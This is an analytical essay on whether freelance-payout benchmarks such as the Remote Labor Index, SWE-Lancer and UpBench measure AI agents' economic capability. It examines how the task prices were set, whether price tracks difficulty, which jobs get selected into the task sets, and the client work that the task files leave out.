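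The result for Fable 5, an Anthropic model, changed slightly after it was first published. In early July, Clark (2026) gave it as 16.1% in *Import AI 464*. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects, so 16.1% corresponds to 35 successes out of 218. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. By late July the figure was 15.8%, probably because the judges had graded more of the missing projects by then.

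Scale Labs doesn't give confidence intervals for these rates. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, the 95% interval would run from about 1% to 5% for the first Manus score and from about 12% to 21% for Fable 5, so the overall rise is much too large to be luck. The small steps near the top of the table could be luck, since a single project separates Manus 1.6 Max from Manus 1.0.

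The rise reflects changes in the test setup as well as better models. At launch, an agent could spend up to $30 on a project, and the average deliverable cost $2.34 to generate. In the 2026 round, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second agent that criticized the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5.

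Fable 5 needed the larger budget because it costs more per word of output, and the Center for AI Safety set the limits so that agents would seldom reach them. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 otherwise worked under similar conditions, so most of the gap between them probably comes from the model. It is harder to say how much of the rise from 4.17% to 8.33% came from Opus 4.8 rather than the new setup, because the Center has not yet studied the effect of budget separately.

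Fable 5 still led the Scale Labs leaderboard in late July 2026. AI companies have released newer models since, so the best agents may well be able to score above 15.8% now.

In late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.8% of UpBench's jobs at the first attempt, Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.9% and GPT-5 19.6%. Yi and colleagues then had experts explain what was wrong with some of the failed work and gave the agents another try. The agents then completed between 18% and 23% of those jobs, which raised the overall completion rates to between 32% and 51%. The experts' time is an extra cost that the job's payout doesn't include.

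Results also varied by type of work. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 68% of the web and software jobs on its own but only 21% of the administrative support jobs, which were mostly data entry and transcription.

GPT-5 completed 19.6% of the jobs in UpBench but 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, even though the UpBench agents had fewer tools and no web access. Both benchmarks consist largely of work that Upwork freelancers were paid to do, but UpBench has small, clearly specified jobs and no design category, while the Remote Labor Index has a lot of video, 3D modeling and graphic design. These differences probably explain part of the gap, but the benchmarks also grade work differently, so it isn't possible to say how much.

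### Prices predicted from skill tags

Noever and McKee wanted a benchmark that anyone could rerun without paying human graders. They started with about 9,000 postings for data analysis jobs on Freelancer.com and turned some of the fixed-price ones into 1,115 short programming exercises. Each exercise has up to four test cases, and a model earns the full price if it passes all of them.

Noever and McKee set the prices with a random forest, a statistical model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts postings by a series of simple questions, such as whether a posting has the tag "machine learning", and predicts a price for each resulting group. They trained the model to predict the midpoint of each posting's price range from up to five skill tags. It accounted for about 65% of the variation in midpoints among postings not used in training. The average predicted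 price was $306.

A reasonable argument for this method is that a model that averages over many similar jobs could come closer to the going rate than any single payout does. Noever and McKee consider the prices in postings noisy and sometimes arbitrary, and real payouts are noisy too.

But these predictions are based on postings, which give a range that a client had in mind or that freelancers bid, not what the client finally paid or whether they hired anyone. Tags also provide very little information about the size of a job. Suppose one client offers $40 for a script that copies a table from a single web page, and another offers $900 for a system that collects prices from 30 websites every week. If both postings have the same five tags and no other posting does, a tree that groups them together predicts $470 for each, which is nearly twelve times the smaller offer and about half the larger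 one.

The exercises also differ from the posted jobs. One client wanted a federated learning algorithm, which trains a model on data spread over many devices, inside a mobile app. Noever and McKee describe reducing such a job to its core, for example by having the model implement only the algorithm. The client's budget would have had to cover the app as well, so even a perfect prediction of what the client would pay for the whole job would be too high a price for the exercise.

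The reported totals are inconsistent too. At an average of $306, the 1,115 exercises would be worth about $341,000, but Noever and McKee put the total at about $1.6 million. They report that Claude 3.5 Haiku earned $1.52 million of it, or 95%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model from the same family, had earned 40% of the money on SWE-Lancer a few months earlier. Haiku's share was most likely higher because its tasks were much easier. Noever and McKee compare them to easy or medium coding practice problems.

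## Does a job's price track its difficulty?

The second premise is that price rises with difficulty, so that doing more expensive jobs shows more capability. Whether this is true depends on what "difficult" means. A job can be difficult because it takes a competent worker many hours, because few people have the skill, because even competent workers often fail at it, or because AI systems often fail at it. Clients on freelance markets have good reasons to pay more for some of these kinds of difficulty than for others.

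### Four meanings of difficulty

A payout can always be split into two parts:

price = hours × earnings per hour

Price should therefore follow hours fairly closely. Somebody who can earn $30 an hour elsewhere won't normally spend 40 hours on a $200 job. But a long job isn't necessarily hard in other ways. Typing up thousands of scanned invoices might take 100 hours, but it takes no more skill than typing up a few.

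A rare skill raises hourly earnings only if enough clients want it. Very few people can translate from Estonian into Welsh, yet they may earn less than an ordinary web programmer. Hourly earnings also depend on the freelancer's country and reputation, so a high rate is weak evidence of a rare skill.

Some of the rarest skills may never get a posted price. Frontside's *Paying Open Source Contributors with Puneet Lath* is an interview with the director of research and development at Expensify, whose jobs make up SWE-Lancer. Lath says posting a bounty works better for smaller and less specialized jobs. When Expensify wanted an expert to review its new navigation code, it looked up the main contributors to the navigation library it was using and considered approaching them directly.

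Whether price follows the chance of failure depends on who pays for a failure. On an hourly contract the client does, so the freelancer has little reason to charge more for a risky job. If the freelancer gets paid only for success, the price has to cover the failed attempts as well:

lowest acceptable price = cost of one attempt / chance of success

If a freelancer is paid only for success, a job that takes $400 worth of time and has a 50% chance of succeeding must pay at least $800. Expensify cuts a contributor's payment by 50%, rather than withholding all of it, for each regression (a new bug caused by the fix) found within a week of release. If a contributor would do a safe job for $1,000, an equally long job with a 40% chance of one regression has to pay $1,250 to be worth the same on average. That 25% premium is fairly small for a large difference in risk.

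Clients can also protect themselves without offering any one worker more. According to Frontside, Expensify once tried hiring two people for the same job, paying both and using the better code. The company stopped because the arrangement created odd incentives.

Prices have the weakest connection with AI failure. Clients and freelancers who agreed on prices before capable agents existed had no reason to consider whether AI could do the job. Those prices can predict AI failure only if AI also tends to fail at jobs that take people a long time or need rare skills. The connection may become stronger in newer data, because clients will probably pay less for work that AI does cheaply. But those lower prices would result from AI's success at the work, and older payouts would not reflect it.

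### Price and hours in the Remote Labor Index

The best direct evidence is a correlation of 0.785 that Mazeika and colleagues found between a project's price and the time it took, both on logarithmic scales. Log scales compare ratios, so going from $100 to $200 counts as much as going from $1,000 to $2,000. Hours account for about 62% of the variance in log price (0.785 squared). Roughly 200 projects have both a price and a time, and the 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.73 to 0.83.

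The other 38% of the variance is a lot in dollars. Mazeika and colleagues describe the prices as roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. For a distribution of this kind, the mean of $633 and the median of $200 are enough to work out the standard deviation of log price:

σ = √(2 × ln(633 / 200)) ≈ 1.52

Among projects that take the same number of hours, the standard deviation falls to 1.52 × √(1 − 0.62), or about 0.94. Since e^0.94 is about 2.6, prices are typically within a factor of 2.6 of the price predicted from hours. If the predicted price is $200, the real price has about a two-thirds chance of being between $80 and $510, and a 95% chance of being between about $30 and $1,260.

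The same approximation for hours implies that a $1,500 project would have taken longer than a $200 project in about 88% of pairs, but longer than a $1,000 project in only about 59%, which is not much better than chance. These are estimates from summary figures rather than counts of real pairs, but they suggest that price is a reasonable guide to hours only when the gap in price is large.

Jobs in the index that took longer did not always pay more. The apartment designs took 22 hours and the earbuds animations took 60, but the apartment job paid more, so the designer earned at least 2.7 times as much per hour as the animator. The earbuds client wanted five short 3D animations, along with the 3D models, and supplied a few pictures to work from.

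The apartment brief asks for three bathroom designs with realistic renders, six furniture layouts, and detailed plans for the lighting, electrical equipment, floor finishes and toilet. Perhaps the price reflects how few people can do both the renders and the technical drawings. The designer may also have lived in a more expensive country, or the animator may have agreed to a price before realizing how long the job would take. The price fits all three explanations. Based on hours alone, the earbuds job should have cost about 2.4 times as much as the apartment job. With this much scatter in prices, however, the shorter of two such jobs would be the more expensive one about a quarter of the time, so this pair is not a rare exception.

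### Why 0.785 may be too flattering

Brand and Burnham acknowledge that self-reported hours may be biased, but take their correlation with pay as a sign that they are somewhat realistic. In the Remote Labor Index, the same freelancer reported both numbers, so the correlation is weaker evidence than if different people had reported them. Someone who remembers charging $600 for an old project, but not how long it took, can divide by their usual rate of $25 an hour and report 24 hours. Someone whose work never had a buyer can multiply the hours by a rate to get a fair price. Either way, the two numbers will agree better than independent records would.

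Honest mistakes have the opposite effect. If freelancers misremember prices and hours at random, or round them off, the measured correlation will be lower than the true one. The published data aren't enough to determine which effect is larger.

Hourly billing also creates a real link between price and hours, but that link has little to do with other kinds of difficulty. If every freelancer charged $20 an hour, price and hours would correlate perfectly whether the hours went into intricate modeling or renaming files. We should therefore expect a high correlation even if the market paid nothing extra for hard work.

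The correlation is also higher because project sizes vary so widely. A two-hour job is easy to rank below a 200-hour one. If the scatter in price stayed the same, the correlation among projects that took 10 to 30 hours would be only about 0.3, so the 0.785 is not a reliable guide for comparing jobs of similar size.

### What a rising bounty means

If a bounty attracts no acceptable proposal, the buyer can raise it until someone capable takes the job. The final price therefore seems to measure the job's difficulty.

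Expensify's system appears to allow for this, since a job's record includes the date of the "last price increase". One such record is in a thread on GitHub, where Expensify keeps its public code. In *Add report action for deleting expenses off of processing reports*, garrettmknight (2024) asked for the app to leave a note whenever somebody deletes an expense from a report awaiting approval. A contributor proposed a solution within about a day, before the job had a price. Nine days after the request, the job opened to outside contributors and a bot added a $250 label. The record lists that day as the last price increase, so the date seems to cover the first price as well as later changes. The price then stayed at $250.

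The thread has no sign that anyone estimated the job's difficulty before the bot added the label. The $250 also didn't cover all of the work, because an Expensify employee wrote the server side of the change and the outside reviewer received a separate $250. The feature took about eight weeks to reach users, partly because the contributor had to wait for the employee's code and for reviews. Those waits were unrelated to the difficulty of the contributor's own part.

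The chat-room job that Expensify listed in May 2024 was also labeled $250, so $250 is probably a standard opening price. Expensify attributes the gap between its $250 fixes and its $32,000 features to complexity, which is believable, although the features presumably also take far longer to build. The opening price can't be used to tell easy jobs from hard ones among the many that start at $250.

A later increase does add information. Suppose a bounty starts at $250, doubles every week, and finds a taker at $1,000. If every suitable contributor had seen the job from the start, the increases would mean that none of them would do it for $500 but one would for $1,000. The job must have been unattractive at $500 because it was long, needed a rare skill or carried a high risk of failure. A long but easy job would produce the same increases, so even in this ideal case the price doesn't show which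 of these reasons applied.

The increases could also have happened because no suitable contributor had noticed the job. For example, two jobs might both open at $250 under the same doubling rule. The first is hard, and every suitable contributor sees it, but none will do it for less than $1,500, so it goes for $2,000 in the fourth week. The second is easy and somebody would do it for $300, but each week there is only a 25% chance that a suitable contributor notices it. The opening price is slightly too low, and the chance that nobody notices the job at $500 or at $1,000 is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. The easy job therefore also reaches $2,000 more than half the time, and it may go even higher.

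Expensify's rules make a shortage of suitable contributors plausible. According to Expensify's *getting started*, new contributors can work on only one job at a time and can't propose solutions for others until their first code has been merged. The guide also says that Expensify ignores proposals made before a job gets its "Help Wanted" label, but reviewers don't seem to apply this strictly, since the contributor in the 2024 thread made the successful proposal more than a week before the label appeared. To make a proposal, contributors have to reproduce the bug and identify its cause, with file names and line numbers, before anyone hires them. A job might attract no proposals in a busy week simply because the people who could do it have other jobs.

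The proposals that arrived before the price went up are the best way to tell the two explanations apart. If five contributors diagnosed a bug and reviewers found all five diagnoses wrong, competent people evidently fail at that job. If no proposals arrived for three weeks and the first one solved the problem, the job was more likely overlooked or underpriced. An evaluator who keeps only the final price loses this information. On its own, a price increase shows that the earlier offer was too low to attract an acceptable proposal at that time, which is some, but not strong, evidence of difficulty.

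Speed can also affect payment. Expensify used to pay 50% more if a contributor's code was merged within three business days and 50% less if it took more than six, so a $1,000 job paid $1,500 when finished quickly and $500 when finished slowly. A job that was harder than it looked was more likely to be slow, so it could pay a third as much as an easy job with the same listed price.

### High prices for easy work

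Buyers sometimes pay well for a job because it is easy. When Expensify opened its code to outsiders, its founder and chief executive wrote that the company had deliberately left some small bugs unfixed to give newcomers an easy way to get involved, and was paying "top dollar" to have them fixed (Barrett, in *Introducing new.expensify, open-source financial group chat, built with React Native*). In the program's first months, Lath spoke of offering $500 or $1,000 per bug, depending on the bug. By 2024, new jobs were appearing at $250. The jobs may have become smaller, but Expensify may also have no longer needed such generous offers once it had regular contributors.

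Lath says many contributors kept returning and became more skilled at working with the company's code. A fix that takes a newcomer two days might take an experienced contributor two hours, but the bounty is the same for both.

Differences between buyers are even larger. SS3D's *Dev Bounties*, the price list of a volunteer game project, sets bounties by how long a job is likely to take, so a higher price within the project means a bigger job. A minor feature earns $30, a major feature $60 and a complete new system $90. But the new system pays about a third as much as the smallest standard job at Expensify, though it is probably much more work. If a benchmark ranked both buyers' jobs by price, a small correction to an expense app would count as more difficult than an entire game system.

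SWE-Lancer, with its single buyer, avoids this problem, but the Remote Labor Index does not.

### AI success on cheap and expensive tasks

The capability claim in the premise depends mostly on whether AI systems fail more often on expensive tasks. Mazeika and colleagues don't report success rates by price band, but they give the automation rate and total earnings of each agent they tested at launch. Dividing an agent's earnings by the number of projects it completed, which can be worked out from its automation rate, gives the average price of those projects.

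| Agent | Projects completed | Dollars earned | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | $1,720 | $287 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | $1,280 | $256 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | $858 | $172 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | $1,180 | $295 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | $520 | $173 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | $210 | $105 |

A few very expensive projects pull the benchmark's mean price up to $633, and a small random selection would usually miss them. Every agent's average price per success is well below that mean, but this doesn't show that agents manage only the cheap jobs. If prices follow the log-normal curve, six projects picked at random would have an average price as low as Manus's roughly a third of the time. Across all six agents, the average is about $231 per success, slightly above the median project price of $200. The agents may have completed some of the same projects, so their results can't be treated as independent tests.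 The results are compatible with either a strong effect of price or no effect.

Later agents have completed more projects, and their success rate did not fall as the projects took humans longer. Longer projects also tend to have higher prices in this benchmark, so a steep fall in success as price rises would be somewhat surprising, but only a breakdown by price could show whether there is one.

*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence of a link. It is a benchmark of 100 office tasks with an average price label of $6.86, and it gives partial credit, scoring each task from 0 to 100%. Zhou and colleagues also multiply each task's score by its price and add up the results. Dividing that sum by the total price of all the tasks, about $686, gives a dollar-weighted score, in which expensive tasks count for more. If price were unrelated to success, this score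 would be about the same as the ordinary average.

| Worker or model | Average score | Dollar-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 27.8% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.9% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.5% | 15.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.5% | 11.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.8% | 11.2% |

The dollar-weighted score is lower in every row, so both the people and the models did worse on the more expensive tasks. A gap of a few percentage points between the two scores can mean a substantially larger gap between cheap and expensive tasks. Suppose half of the tasks cost three times as much as the other half. GLM-5.2 would get the two scores in the table if it averaged about 26% on the cheap tasks and 9% on the expensive ones. For Qwen3.7-Plus, the same calculation gives about 22% and 14%. Price seems to matter much more for GLM-5.2 than for Qwen3.7-Plus, although with 100 tasks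 a few expensive ones could account for much of that difference.

The human row reflects workers' risk of failure, which the Remote Labor Index can't measure because Mazeika and colleagues kept only projects that a professional had completed successfully. In OfficeVal, the human score comes from the best attempt at each task by junior office workers, and 29% of those attempts still scored zero. So within this set of tasks, a higher price goes with a higher risk of failure for people as well as for AI.

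This is weaker evidence about markets than it seems because of how the prices were set. Only about 20% come from practitioners' experience of outsourcing similar work. Experts estimated the rest from the type of occupation, the usual pay and the task's complexity. If experts give complex tasks higher prices, and both people and models do worse on complex tasks, then price will predict failure even if no client would have paid extra for the complexity.

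OfficeVal could also provide a better test of whether price tracks hours than the Remote Labor Index does. At least two workers were timed on each task, and the price labels came from other people, so nobody could set one number to match the other. Zhou and colleagues don't report the correlation, but they have published both numbers for every task, so anyone can calculate it. It would be most informative for the 20 or so tasks with prices from practitioners, though with so few tasks it would be very uncertain.

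## Which jobs get outsourced and which reach a task set

The third premise is that the priced jobs represent the wider work. But a job can become a benchmark task only if a company is willing to contract it out, posts it and finds someone who completes it. Then somebody with rights to the files must agree to share them, a judge must be able to grade the result, and whoever builds the benchmark must decide to keep the job.

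The jobs that remain after filtering are not a random sample of the original work, so a selection effect distorts the scores. If a filter removes work that AI does badly, scores on the remaining tasks will be higher than they would be across all the original work, and if it removes work that AI does well, they will be lower.

### Why companies keep most work in-house

Most work is never sold as a separate job. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) explained this by the costs of using a market. A buyer has to find out prices, negotiate, draw up a contract, inspect the work and settle disputes. When these transaction costs exceed the cost of having a manager direct an employee, the work stays inside the firm, as it does when someone spends ten minutes correcting the figures in a colleague's slides.

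Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, also a Nobel lecture, turned this into a prediction about which work companies outsource. The choice depends largely on asset specificity, meaning how much value an investment loses if its owner uses it elsewhere. Knowledge counts as an asset here. A bookkeeper who knows a popular accounting program can use that knowledge for any client who uses the program, but someone who has spent two years learning the quirks of one company's billing system can't use that knowledge elsewhere. A job may attract many bidders at first, but the winner learns things the others don't know, so there is little real competition when the contract comes up for renewal. Companies tend to use long-term contracts or employees for such work.

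The blog post *To Bounty or Not To Bounty* applies similar reasoning to software. A programmer who joins a project first has to learn its code and conventions, which produces almost nothing for the project and is of little use anywhere else. The cost per task is then

hours per task = hours of learning ÷ number of tasks + hours of work

Suppose the code takes 20 hours to learn and each task then takes 4 hours. A newcomer who does one task spends 24 hours on it, while somebody who does 50 tasks averages 4.4 hours on each. At $40 an hour, the newcomer needs $960 for a job that would cost the company $160 if one of its own engineers did it. A programmer can avoid this problem by taking bounties from only one project, but then they are effectively an employee. Security bounties are an exception, according to the post, because people who know how to find security flaws can do so in unfamiliar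 code. This explanation based on learning time is a hypothesis without data behind it, though it fits the fact that many of Expensify's contributors kept coming back.

Expensify's discussions suggest that it outsourced jobs that needed little context. LessWrong user naterush found a comment on one SWE-Lancer issue from somebody who doubted that it suited outside contractors and asked Expensify whether it felt "well-contained enough for you to bounty it". naterush concluded that SWE-Lancer samples only the changes to Expensify's code that need little context. A single comment can't show how many issues Expensify kept for its own staff, but its research director has said that bounties work better for smaller and less specialized jobs.

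naterush also thought that the benchmark was unfair to agents in other ways. They didn't receive the comments on an issue, which sometimes described how to design the solution, and they couldn't see the screenshots or videos that came with about 75% of the issues. SWE-Lancer may therefore have contained unusually easy jobs and still have made them harder for the first agents than they were for the freelancers.

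An agent starts each task without inside knowledge, so leaving out work that depends on it probably makes SWE-Lancer easier than the average change to Expensify's code. The effect is less clear for freelance work in general, because a skill can be useful to many clients and still be difficult. A company that needs one 3D product animation a year will hire a freelancer, who can use the same skill for other clients. Its own staff spend part of every week on routine work, such as updating a standard spreadsheet, that an agent might do well. A task set drawn only from outsourced work excludes some of these easy tasks as well as those that need a lot of context.

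### From posted jobs to finished ones

Companies contract out a lot of work without posting it on a platform. A company buying a competitor, for example, will call a law firm it already knows. Upwork mainly attracts short projects, which according to Brookings usually have a clear timeline or well-defined deliverables. The contracts that never reach a platform are probably larger and depend more on trust, so leaving them out should make a benchmark easier. Even so, Upwork is large, with about 800,000 active clients and more than 3 million job posts a year, according to Rabinovich (2025) in *Upwork’s New Human+Agent Productivity Index Reveals Up to 70% Boost*.

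Some freelance jobs are trials for a bigger one. In one of the five sample jobs Upwork gives from UpBench, a company wants a 500-word medical blog post, but it is ultimately looking for a full-time writer for more than 45 hours a week and is using the blog post to see whether the two sides suit each other. The benchmark includes the blog post but not the full-time job it might have led to.

AI also affects which jobs clients post. A client who can get an acceptable translation from a chatbot has no reason to hire anyone, and translation contracts on Upwork fell relative to work less exposed to AI after ChatGPT came out. Because the easiest work for AI has started to disappear from the market, newer samples of posted jobs are harder for AI than older ones.

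Most job posts don't lead to a hire. In Horton's minimum-wage experiment, only 35% of the openings without a minimum wage did. Presumably some of the other requests were vague, some budgets were too low, some jobs attracted no suitable applicants and some clients changed their minds. UpBench and the Remote Labor Index keep only jobs that a freelancer completed successfully. If jobs that people fail at also tend to be hard for AI, this makes both benchmarks easier.

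It also makes people look more reliable than they are, since a second, equally good freelancer would probably fail some of the same jobs.

### Jobs whose files somebody can share

When Mazeika and colleagues bought old projects for the Remote Labor Index, they accepted only work that freelancers confirmed they had the right to sell. That rules out many jobs with confidential files, such as a financial model for a company about to be sold. A freelancer could ask the client for permission, but the average payment of $41 is little incentive to ask.

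Mazeika and colleagues also left out most legal work because the files contain personal information. For other work, they disguised the clients. Upwork excluded every job with personally identifiable information. It is unclear whether these exclusions make the remaining tasks easier or harder for AI. Legal and financial jobs involve a lot of text, which AI handles relatively well, but they can also depend on facts that only the client knows.

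Freelancers who sell old work also choose which pieces to offer, and many will pick ones they are proud of. The freelancers whom Mazeika and colleagues recruited had earned an average of $23,364 on Upwork over 89 jobs, or about $262 per job, compared with $633 for the average project in the index. A few very expensive projects raise the index average, and some of the work may have come from outside Upwork, but the gap suggests that larger pieces were more likely to be included. If the pieces were also better than the freelancers' usual work, the benchmark is harder, because the judges compare each AI deliverable with the human one.

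### Jobs that somebody can grade

Mazeika and colleagues started with the 64 categories in Upwork's classification of freelance work and removed those that didn't suit a standardized test. They report 43 remaining categories in the main text and 45 in the appendix, where they also list 18 exclusions, which would leave 46. These differences are small and don't affect the results.

Several of the rules make the index easier for AI. Mazeika and colleagues excluded categories of work that are open-ended, need a team or require talking to the client, including project management, recruiting and coaching. An agent that produces good files might still be bad at this kind of work. These rules also removed customer service, although chatbots already handle some of it, so not every excluded category would have lowered the scores.

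Another rule makes the index harder. The judges work in a web-based viewer, so Mazeika and colleagues left out desktop, mobile and back-end (server-side) development, and current agents are relatively good at programming. They also left out search engine optimization, because its results take time to appear and the judges have to be able to grade the work on the spot. It is hard to guess how well agents would do at search engine optimization.

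Mazeika and colleagues then checked the 550 projects that freelancers had supplied again and kept 207. They dropped projects if the brief and files left out necessary information, if the work involved human interaction, or if the viewer couldn't display the files. Removing incomplete briefs helps agents, because someone has already confirmed that the files contain everything the agents need.

The finished index covers 23 of the 64 categories. Its category list omits accounting and bookkeeping, machine learning, and all of IT and networking, although none of them is among the 18 exclusions. Much of this work consists of text, numbers and code, so its absence probably makes the index harder for AI.

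### Leaving out what AI can already do

Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing because AI could already do many of these projects, so including them would have provided little information. They also excluded business writing and copywriting. They excluded whole categories, and say they did not remove individual projects from other categories when a model had solved them. This makes the bias smaller than if they had tested every project on a model and kept only those it failed.

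The exclusion is sensible for a benchmark that is supposed to track progress, since a task that every agent passes can't show which agent is better. It is a problem for anyone who reads the automation rate as the share of freelance work that AI can do. Suppose writing makes up 10% of the wider market and an agent succeeds at half of it. An agent that completes 2.5% of the other projects would then have an overall rate of

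0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 50% = 7.25%

which is almost three times as high. For a newer agent the difference is smaller. The top score on the index was still 15.8% on September 7, 2026, according to Yanakiev (2026), in *Can AI Agents Replace Freelancers?*, and the same calculation raises it to 19.2%.

The 50% is an assumption, and UpBench doesn't settle the right number. On its 43 writing jobs, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 51% on the first attempt, GPT-5 14% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4%. But some of the grading looks unreliable. The client for the medical blog post promised to provide the topic later, yet the rubric requires a post about obesity, with a particular title and a particular doctor's name. The rubric seems to describe one finished post, so an agent that hadn't seen it could write a good post about diabetes and fail.

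Upwork's researchers, by contrast, wanted tasks at which agents had a reasonable chance of success, so they excluded jobs whose price changed or that needed substantial follow-up questions. About 90% of the budgets were between $10 and $200. *Towards Real-World Evaluation of Agentic Work in Freelance Marketplaces*, by Terzolo, Yi and colleagues, describes an earlier benchmark from the same group that used an automated agent to assess whether each job was feasible. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they sampled for feasibility and did not try to mirror the marketplace.

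Rabinovich, Upwork's chief technology officer, says simple jobs like these make up less than 6% of the platform's sales. Claude Sonnet 4's completion rate on the benchmark was 39.8%. An agent that completed that share of the simple jobs by value would cover at most about 2.4% of Upwork's sales. The benchmark doesn't measure how agents would perform on the rest. Upwork considers most of that work unsuitable for agents, but it has an interest in that conclusion because it earns its money from human freelancers.

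### The comparison with 275 Upwork jobs

Mazeika and colleagues accept that their filtering changed the mix of projects slightly but still call the result highly representative. Their main evidence is a comparison with 275 completed jobs from a random sample of 60 Upwork freelancers. The average completion time of these jobs matched the index's 28.9 hours.

Benchmark authors often choose small tasks because they are cheap to collect and grade. The comparison suggests that Mazeika and colleagues did not, but the match is fairly rough. If the hours on Upwork vary as much as those in the index, an average of 29 hours from 275 independent jobs would have a 95% interval of about 21 to 37 hours. The real uncertainty is larger because the jobs come from only 60 people, and one person's jobs tend to be alike. Upwork also tracks time mainly on hourly contracts, so the sample may contain few fixed-price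 jobs.

Two sets of jobs can also take the same time and have little else in common. Comparing only hours does not distinguish twenty-nine hours of animation from twenty-nine hours of bookkeeping, or a job with a complete brief from an equally long one that needed ten phone calls.

Mazeika and colleagues had a language model sort projects into software, research and writing, and everything else. They concluded that earlier benchmarks had concentrated too much on software and writing, and that the Remote Labor Index was much closer to the real market. The model read project briefs for the index but only category names for Upwork, so chemical engineering counts as much as web development, however many jobs each has. The researchers acknowledge this in the appendix and add that the actual jobs on Upwork are more skewed toward software than the categories are.

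The index probably has too little software work to represent Upwork, which would make it harder for AI than the platform as a whole. The mix matters because success rates vary widely between categories. In UpBench, GPT-5 completed 53% of the web and software jobs at the first attempt but only 6% of the administrative ones. At those rates, it would complete about 30% of a set split equally between the two, and about 11% of a set that was one-tenth software and the rest administrative. Researchers who knew Upwork's real mix could correct for this by weighting the categories to match, but not for content writing, because the index has no success rate for it.

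### How 43 benchmarks compare with the US labor market

Upwork accounts for only a small part of all work. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, including SWE-Lancer, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, with US employment and wages. They sampled 10,288 of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks and had GPT-5 match each one to job families and skills in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Two people checked 90 of the tasks, and their agreement with the model was about 90%.

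The benchmarks concentrate heavily on computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment, according to Wang and colleagues. Some other job families also consist mostly of digital tasks but hardly appear in them.

| Job family | Share of its tasks that are digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
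| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

*Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the study, reports that about 11 million US managers earn a total of $1,326 billion a year, while 5.2 million computer and mathematical workers earn $564 billion. It counts 8,622 benchmark examples for computing and 676 for management, although the 1.4% in the study implies only about 270 for management. Even with the higher count, the benchmarks have about 27 times as many examples per computing worker as per manager.

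The 7.6% probably refers to digital work alone, since 5.2 million people are 7.6% of about 68 million, which is less than half the number of US workers. If so, computing's share of all jobs is even smaller.

Wang and colleagues also counted how many of O*NET's 23 job families each benchmark touches. GDPval, which chose its occupations for their economic importance, touches the most, with 11. The Remote Labor Index touches 5 and SWE-Lancer 2. The Remote Labor Index's count is too low, because Wang and colleagues could use only nine of its projects and most of the others are private. A single task is enough for a family to count, so GDPval doesn't necessarily represent the work in all 11 of its families.

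Mazeika and colleagues considered using O*NET but decided against it because it describes employees' continuing duties, and they were studying self-contained projects. That is reasonable if the goal is to represent freelance work, but the comparison with O*NET becomes more relevant as claims about AI and jobs get broader.

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance mostly to convenience, since researchers prefer tasks with clear instructions and results that are easy to check. They found a similar imbalance in skills. Many benchmark tasks involve getting information or working with computers, while very few involve interacting with other people, which is part of most jobs. Coding is one of the things agents do best, so an average score across these benchmarks probably overstates how well agents would do at office work in general. Adding more management and legal tasks would help, but they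 are hard to collect because the files are often confidential and it can take months to find out whether a manager's decision was good.

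## Client work that the task files leave out

The fourth premise is that the task file contains the work that the price covered. A freelancer's price has to cover making the deliverable and the client work around it, such as winning the job, finding out what the client wants and making changes. Even a typical freelance job can lose some of this work when an evaluator turns it into a benchmark task.

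### What a payout has to cover

One sample job that Upwork has published from UpBench is to copy a list of American banks from a website into a spreadsheet. The client told applicants to type "Banks" at the top of their proposals to prove that they had read the post. A freelancer had to find the post, write a proposal and beat the other applicants to get the job, whereas an agent is given it without applying.

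Another client wants a web page translated into Italian and invites applicants to ask questions. The attached file is about Palermo airport, but the rubric requires a page for Napoli Airport. The post gives the length as 1,500 words in one place and about 1,600 in another, and the rubric requires 1,675. Some of these discrepancies may be the rubric writer's mistake, but a translator could resolve them with one message to the client, and an agent can't contact the client.

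The table lists the parts of a freelance job and shows which ones an agent must handle in the three benchmarks that use payouts.

| Part of the job | Remote Labor Index | SWE-Lancer coding tasks | UpBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and winning the client | No | No | No |
| Working out what the client wants | Mostly settled in advance | Partly, since the agent must diagnose the bug | Mostly settled in advance |
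| Asking questions | No | No | No |
| Making the deliverable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Showing drafts and revising | Only with an AI critic, since 2026 | No | Only in the second attempt |
| Getting the work accepted | Judges replace the client | Tests replace the client | A rubric replaces the client |
| Fixing faults later | No | No | No |
| Risking not being paid | No | No | No |

The AI critic in the Remote Labor Index presumably has no information about the client's wishes beyond the brief, so it can detect that a video is too short but not that the client dislikes the music.

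GDPval has similar gaps, although its prices don't come from sales. It excludes communication between people and gives the model the full context in a single prompt. Brand and Burnham consider this setup more realistic for freelance projects than for office work, because freelancers start with less context. That is fair for freelancers who already have a good brief, but on many jobs the freelancer first helps improve the brief.

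### How much time goes unpaid

The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, surveyed workers on freelance platforms in 2019 and 2020. According to its *World Employment and Social Outlook 2021*, they spent about 23 minutes on unpaid work for every hour of paid work. They earned an average of $11.20 per paid hour, or $7.60 per hour when unpaid time is included.

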